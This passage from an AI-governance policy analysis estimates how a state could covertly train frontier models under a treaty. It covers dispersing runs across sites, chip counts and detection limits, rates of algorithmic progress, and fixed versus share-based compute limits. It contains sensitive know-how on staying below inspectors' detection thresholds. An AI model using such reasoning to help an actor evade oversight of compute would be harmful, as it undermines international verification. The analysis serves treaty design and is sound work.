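Long agent tasks can also require many simulated computers. Cursor gave each attempt its own, and its system manages hundreds of thousands of them per cluster, on ordinary processors in four regions. The system also saves copies of unfinished work so that a long attempt doesn't have to start over after a fault. But long tasks make updates less frequent. Xiaomi's run took 30 steps over roughly five days, or one update about every four hours, which leaves plenty of time to send the weights.

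Spreading a run across sites takes skilled engineers, and each extra site needs premises, power and staff. It also needs a connection to the trainer, whereas an operator can cut a single cluster off from the outside world entirely. Dispersal therefore makes a run less visible from above but probably gives human sources and intelligence services more to find.

### Pretraining over the internet is further behind

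Researchers have also tried to disperse pretraining, with more difficulty. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. When they published it in March 2026, it was the largest collaborative run of its kind. Each participant had at least eight B200s and trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps at a time, then compressed its proposed changes by a factor of more than 146 before sending them.

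Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1 against 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). Meta's model was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, so the dispersed run made decent use of its data. The two models' data and methods differ too much to isolate the effect of dispersing the training.

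Clark estimates that the run used about 160 chips, while frontier models take tens or hundreds of thousands. By the standard formula, its pretraining took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/200 of the 10^26 that the largest runs had passed in 2025. Recruiting more participants would not be enough to close that gap, because each one has to hold the model's full training state. A trillion-parameter model would need about 14 times as much memory at every site.

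A state that starts from a permitted base model can skip most of this, but it may still need mid-training, which works like pretraining. A trillion tokens of mid-training for a model like Xiaomi's would take about half as much compute as training Covenant-72B did. Dispersed training has therefore already reached that much compute, though not with a model of that size.

### Following chips and people instead of buildings

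Scher and Thiergart described this problem in November 2024, before any of these RL systems existed. They imagined a state dividing a run on 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if dividing the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, they thought a state determined to violate an agreement could easily afford it. Their example concerned pretraining, which is harder to divide among sites than RL, so their argument is stronger for RL.

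Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should mainly track chips rather than search for data centres. Splitting a run among 20 buildings changes how each one looks, but the same number of chips must still leave a factory and disappear from the records. Fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips, so supply-chain records have few starting points to cover. Chips are also closer to what a treaty regulates than data centres are. More than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI when they wrote, so inspecting every medium-sized data centre would waste effort on irrelevant sites. It might also require access to a government's classified networks. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor construction, because the two methods support each other.

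For a dispersed run, the number of chips a state can hide matters more than the size of any one building. The AI Futures Project's estimates, applied to today's chip stock, put that number between 20,000 and 280,000. Repeating the training behind Composer 2.5 in 90 days would take about 17,500 H100s, so a state could probably hide enough chips for it. Repeating what xAI claimed for Grok 4 would take 100,000 to 310,000, which a state could hide only if chips were poorly tracked. Good chip records could therefore prevent a secret run on the scale xAI claimed, even if no building revealed it, but not a run like Xiaomi's, which needs at most 600 chips over the same period.

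People are the other source of evidence that does not depend on the size of a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verification system must rule out large, decentralised collections of chips, among other things. It proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and much of that technology does not exist yet. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which governments could begin using with fairly little preparation.

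It is uncertain how well these three would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. More people would probably know about a dispersed run. But Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a small run falls below its intended scope however many sites it uses.

A state might also use chips in declared data centres, where inspectors know the location but have to find out what the chips are doing. On monitored chips, RL resembles ordinary use of a model because both consist largely of generating text. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone constrain hidden computation only weakly, and that verifiers can set much tighter limits when they have more access to the work. A treaty would therefore need to give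 inspectors more than power measurements. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections can often substitute for monitoring technology that is not ready, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

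## How the compute needed for a violation changes over time

The chip counts so far are for a violation committed today. A treaty would have to last for years, while better methods and hardware would reduce the number of chips needed to train any given capability. Meanwhile, leading developers may use more and more compute for RL. The first trend shrinks the site a violator needs, and the second can enlarge it, depending on the violator's goal.

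### A simple model

A capability costs the most compute when a developer first reaches it. The number of chips a state needs to repeat the work in 90 days is roughly

chips = C₀ / (9.6 × 10^20 × A × H)

C₀ is the RL compute the capability required when it first appeared, and 9.6 × 10^20 is the number of useful operations an H100 performs in 90 days at 12.5 per cent utilisation. A, the gain in algorithmic efficiency, is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed since then. H is the gain in chip performance. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, A equals a^t after t years.

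Chips improve more slowly than methods. Nvidia announced the B200 two years after the H100, so its 2.5-fold advantage works out to 1.6-fold a year. Work per watt, which matters more for detection, rose about 1.8-fold over the same period, or 1.3-fold a year. These rates are only a rough guide because they come from a single change of chip generation.

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 10,000 H100s and 10 MW, which puts its site at the detection limit. If methods improve threefold a year and the state also gets chips one generation newer, the same result would take about 460 chips and 0.6 MW two years later, and the site would resemble a supermarket.

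### How fast methods improve

Treaty researchers usually assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) explains that this figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and measured only pretraining. Scher and colleagues use this figure in their draft treaty to argue that the clusters inspectors must watch would shrink threefold a year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They also warn that progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equivalent to almost two years of average progress.

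A newer estimate is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the training methods and data stayed the same, so differences in score mostly reflected compute. On average, tenfold more compute added about 0.39 points. Among the best models, better methods added about 0.30 points a year on top of what extra compute explained. Gaining those 0.30 points through compute alone would take

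e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much

where 0.168 is the number of points gained each time compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The answer depends heavily on the choice of model family. Llama 2 gives fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

A MIRI study found much faster progress, but it measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's general index, the study found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median line implies a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives nearly 60-fold. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on a leader's outputs and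 already know the goal is achievable.

The individual lines vary widely, from a twofold fall each year at one score level to a 30,000-fold fall at another. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and noted that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were producing the result, but withdrew the claim when a rerun without them still gave 16-fold and 44-fold. The two sides ended up fairly close, with the study's author expecting about 20-fold over the next year (80 per cent range 2 to 200) and the critic agreeing that threefold was too low for catch-up.

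The critic also forecast that by the end of September 2026, some model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score of 66 on the index with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training, one-thirteenth of the roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used. The forecast is hard to check because the index seems to have changed since then, as the best open model of September 2026 scored only 46.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the literature, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. Its author adds that this estimate might change from day to day.

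### Why none of these rates is quite the right one

Nobody has measured how fast RL itself becomes more efficient. According to Epoch AI, no existing estimate fully captures post-training, because developers have published too little about the compute they use for it. Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives no annual rate for the improvement in RL since o1 and o3.

The recent estimates may also count the arrival of RL as a gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Adopting RL let developers get far more capability from the same pretraining, but a violator that already uses RL can't repeat that gain. The compute it needs may therefore fall more slowly than the recent estimates imply.

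The benefit from algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the reconstructed efficiency gains at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Epoch AI cites an example from the paper in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If RL methods behave the same way, a small violator benefits less from progress than a large developer. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the result to treaty-scale runs means extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude.

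All the rates also come from years when thousands of researchers worked openly with growing amounts of compute. A treaty would change those conditions, perhaps intentionally.

### Matching a frontier that keeps advancing

If some states stay outside a treaty and keep building better models, or the treaty lets a supervised international project do so, a state that wants to match the leaders has to keep up with their compute. Better methods don't help it much, because the leaders use them too, so A cancels out.

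RL compute at the frontier would grow fourfold a year if it kept pace with the recent growth of the largest training runs. Since computation per watt improves 1.3-fold a year, the electricity needed to match it would grow about threefold. A rising RL share would add to this growth. If the leaders double RL compute relative to pretraining while pretraining stays the same, a violator needs twice as many chips to match them. A state trying to do so would already be detectable if the leaders spend 10^26 FLOP on RL, roughly what xAI's claims about Grok 4 imply, and it would become easier to detect every year.

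A state would need much less compute if it stayed a year behind the frontier. At the assumed growth rate, the frontier took a quarter as much compute a year ago. A year of better methods divides that again, by 3 on the slow estimate and by 16 on the faster catch-up estimate, so the state would need about 8,300 or 1,600 H100s instead of 100,000. Both sites would start below the detection limit, but they would have to grow with the frontier to stay exactly one year behind. The larger site would cross the limit within a few months and the smaller one after about 20 months.

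This is the best case for the idea that RL growth restores detectability, but it depends on that growth continuing. Epoch AI observes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. If the leaders' RL compute stopped growing, the state could stay a year behind them without ever expanding its site.

### Going one step beyond a frozen frontier

Suppose the treaty works and everyone else stops, but one state wants to secretly train a model somewhat better than any that existed when the treaty began. Assume that this would take 10^26 FLOP of RL with the methods available at that time, or about 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Because the capability the state is aiming for is fixed, every improvement in methods reduces the compute it needs and therefore the size of the site.

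The time until the run fits into a site of a given size is

t = log(100,000 / chips at that site) / log(a)

The table leaves out any improvement in chips.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Until 10,000 chips suffice | Until 1,000 suffice | Until 100 suffice | Until 16 suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (pretraining, 2012 to 2023) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.0 years |
| 6 times (frontier models, excluding distilled ones) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
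| 16 times (catch-up, median) | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |

The number of chips needed for the run falls to the detection limit of 10,000 between ten months and about two years after the freeze. It takes three times as long to fall to 100, and somewhat longer to fall within the MIRI draft's cap of 16 undeclared chips. On the slowest of these schedules, a state that owned B200s instead of H100s would be about six months ahead.

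The slower rates probably fit this case better. Catch-up is fast partly because a leader has already shown what works and can serve as a teacher. A state trying to surpass every existing model has neither advantage. The 16-fold rate better fits a violation in which the state tries to reproduce a closed model that existed before the freeze.

In this case, a rising RL share increases the compute needed for a violation only if the rise happens before the treaty begins. If developers had used ten times as much compute on RL by then, so that the next step took 10^27 FLOP, a violator would initially need a site ten times larger. The required site would shrink to the detection limit after 4.2 years instead of 2.1 at the slow rate, and after 20 months instead of 10 at the fast rate. Heavy use of RL compute before a freeze would therefore delay the point at which a violation can be hidden, but not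 prevent it.

The violator can also bring that day forward by spreading the run over a full year. A run of that length needs only 26,000 chips at the start of the freeze, and at the threefold rate that number falls to 10,000 in about ten months. The violator would then finish the model almost two years after the freeze began, half a year sooner than if it waited for a 90-day run to need only 10,000 chips. At the 16-fold rate, waiting for the 90-day run is quicker.

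Ord's estimates suggest that a developer could do a hundredth of the RL and make up for it with ten times as much inference. That extra inference also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI estimates that the price of inference at a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. If that continued, ten times as much inference would cost what the original amount costs now after 12 to 17 months, although part of the fall comes from new chips and from research that a treaty might stop.

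### Gaining one narrow capability

A state that wants a single skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, needs only the part of the leaders' RL that produces it.

Suppose a closed model acquired the skill during an RL run of 10^25 FLOP, and 4 per cent of the run went to that skill, the same share as cybersecurity tasks had in Xiaomi's training. That is 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 420 H100s running for 90 days. The true figure could be higher, because practice in programming presumably also helps with cybersecurity. But even if the state had to use as much compute as a quarter of the run, it would need only 2,600 chips for the same period. At the threefold annual decline, the requirement of 420 chips would fall to 16 in about three years.

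A rising RL share barely changes this requirement when the additional compute goes to other skills. It may even lower the requirement if leading developers publish better recipes or sell access to models that can act as teachers. The exception would be a skill that appears only after very large amounts of RL, such as working alone for days on a difficult attack. C₀ would then be large, and the state would face a smaller version of the frozen case, with a site that starts out visible and then shrinks.

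### Slowing the decline by restricting research

If better methods make violations easier to hide, a treaty can try to stop the methods from improving. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities, new approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. An international body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list.

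The draft's definition of AI methods sensibly includes the selection and generation of training data. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms, so a ban on new algorithms alone might miss most of it.

If restrictions halved the pace of research, so that two years brought the progress one year brings now, every time in the table above would double. If progress fell to 1.2-fold a year, the run would take more than 12 years to shrink to the detection limit. It is unknown whether restrictions can slow progress this much, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans among the questions that still need quantifying.

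According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If so, a cap on training would slow research even without a separate ban on it. Researchers are also easier to monitor than ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. They propose interviews, embedded auditors and checks on where former researchers work. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors, and a state would have some trouble moving that many known specialists into a secret programme unnoticed.

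The main objection to the research ban is that a violator can ignore it. A state prepared to hide 10,000 chips will also let its own scientists continue their research, and they can still use everything published before the ban. Scher and colleagues concede that a search for new approaches might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and that inspectors would probably miss it. Such a group could also test its ideas in runs too small to need approval. The ban would still deprive the violator of the rest of the world's help, which probably matters a good deal. It would take longest to work in the catch-up case, because staff who leave the closed developers carry unpublished methods with them.

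Treaty members can also respond by lowering the limits. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. To keep pace with threefold annual progress, the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would have to fall below 10^22 in a little over two years. The lower limit would allow the same level of capability but would be harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to find a cluster of 10 chips instead of 100.

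### Growing through chips instead of ideas

In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project scenario, governments slow research in another way. They hold back progress in algorithms, so AI continues to improve mostly because the monitored projects get more chips. The reasoning is that a secret project could copy a new algorithm but couldn't copy a data centre.

In a hypothetical case, a lawful project has 100,000 chips and a secret one has 10,000. If the lawful project finds methods that make its training ten times as effective, and those methods leak, the secret project also becomes ten times as effective and can reach a capability that was previously beyond it. If the lawful project buys 900,000 more chips instead, the secret project gains nothing and is less likely to match the frontier. A state that wanted to keep up would need a site far above the detection limit.

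In the discussion that the AI Futures Project started about the scenario, one reader argued that the plan does too little to stop researchers from sharing what they learn, and that somebody may publish an algorithm efficient enough to be dangerous on modest hardware. Someone replied that this was overstated, because the plan makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another participant objected to the alternative of keeping discoveries secret between Washington and Beijing, because both governments would know about any breakthrough and could use it in secret projects of their own. This is a serious weakness where covert post-training is concerned, since the two governments best able to hide chips would also have the best methods.

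The growing stock of chips is also a risk, because a state can hide more of them as the stock grows unless the records improve. If the agreement collapsed, its members would also have a lot of hardware ready for a race. A contributor to the scenario prefers the reverse arrangement, in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips and accept that algorithms will keep improving, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most gains in efficiency depend on scale, which would support this approach. But restricting chips does little about a narrow capability that already needs only a few hundred of them.

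### Better base models for nothing

The formula assumes that the violator always starts from the same base model, but developers keep releasing better ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A state that wants the capabilities of today's best closed models may therefore not need to train in secret if it can wait about four months and download an equivalent open model.

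A new model release can reduce the compute a state needs for a violation. For example, a state with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro would have needed several hundred chips, and probably more, to match that model's successor in programming. After September 2026, it could download the successor instead. If the state wanted a somewhat more capable model than the successor, starting from the successor would still save most of the work. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that further RL is also more productive on a stronger base model.

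A four-month lead is also small in terms of compute. The frontier gains about 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about 0.18 points in four months. With methods unchanged, closing that gap would take about three times as much training compute. This estimate comes from families of models that differ in pretraining, so it is weak evidence of how much RL would close the same gap. But it suggests that a freeze would leave the permitted open models only modestly behind the best closed ones.

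How long the releases continue depends on the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could lawfully train a new base model above 10^24 FLOP, so the permitted models would stay roughly as good as they were when the treaty began. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, open developers could keep publishing for years, and each release would reduce what a violator had to do in secret. Negotiations might make matters worse if developers hurried to publish their models before the rules took effect. Open models can also lag further behind in some skills than the average suggests. One can equal the leading models in ordinary programming and still trail them badly in writing cyberattacks.

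### Fixed limits and limits set as a share

The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, whatever the base model. A threshold can also be set as a share of the original model's training compute, as in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model counts as the provider of a new one, with the legal duties that follow, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models presumed to pose systemic risks and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

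The Commission wrote this rule to decide who is responsible for a model, and exceeding the share is legal. If a treaty used the share as a limit, it would have the following effect.

| Compute used for the original model | One-third of it | H100s for 90 days | MIRI limit as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (a small model) | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 to 4 | 1,000% |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 10^24 FLOP | 1,040 | 3.3% |
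| 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,600 | 1.3% |
| 10^26 FLOP (a possible future open model) | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 35,000 | 0.1% |

A limit set as a share of the original training compute allows more further training as base models grow, which is the wrong direction for safety. The strongest permitted model would get the largest allowance, although it needs the least further training. Xiaomi's RL run used at most 3 per cent of the original compute and DeepSeek-R1's about 2 per cent, so neither would come close to the limit. Cursor's Composer 2, with about three times the compute of its base model, would easily exceed it.

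This is also the only type of rule under which a rising RL share directly leads to more violations. If effective post-training required as much compute as pretraining, every serious run would break a one-third limit. For base models above about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a violation would also require a site at or above the detection limit. Inspectors could then enforce the rule fairly well, but mainly because it permits nearly everything they cannot detect. A state could run Xiaomi's recipe on such a model many times over without breaking the rule.

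A fixed limit has the opposite problem, because it forbids runs small enough to do on hardware that fits in a shop. It does stay strict as base models grow, and the capability gain it allows increases only as methods improve. Drafters could combine the two by applying whichever limit is lower. The share would then set the limit for models trained with less than 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the fixed limit would apply to larger ones. Drafters would also have to decide whether to count successive modifications together, since a state could otherwise stay under either limit by splitting one long run into several short ones.
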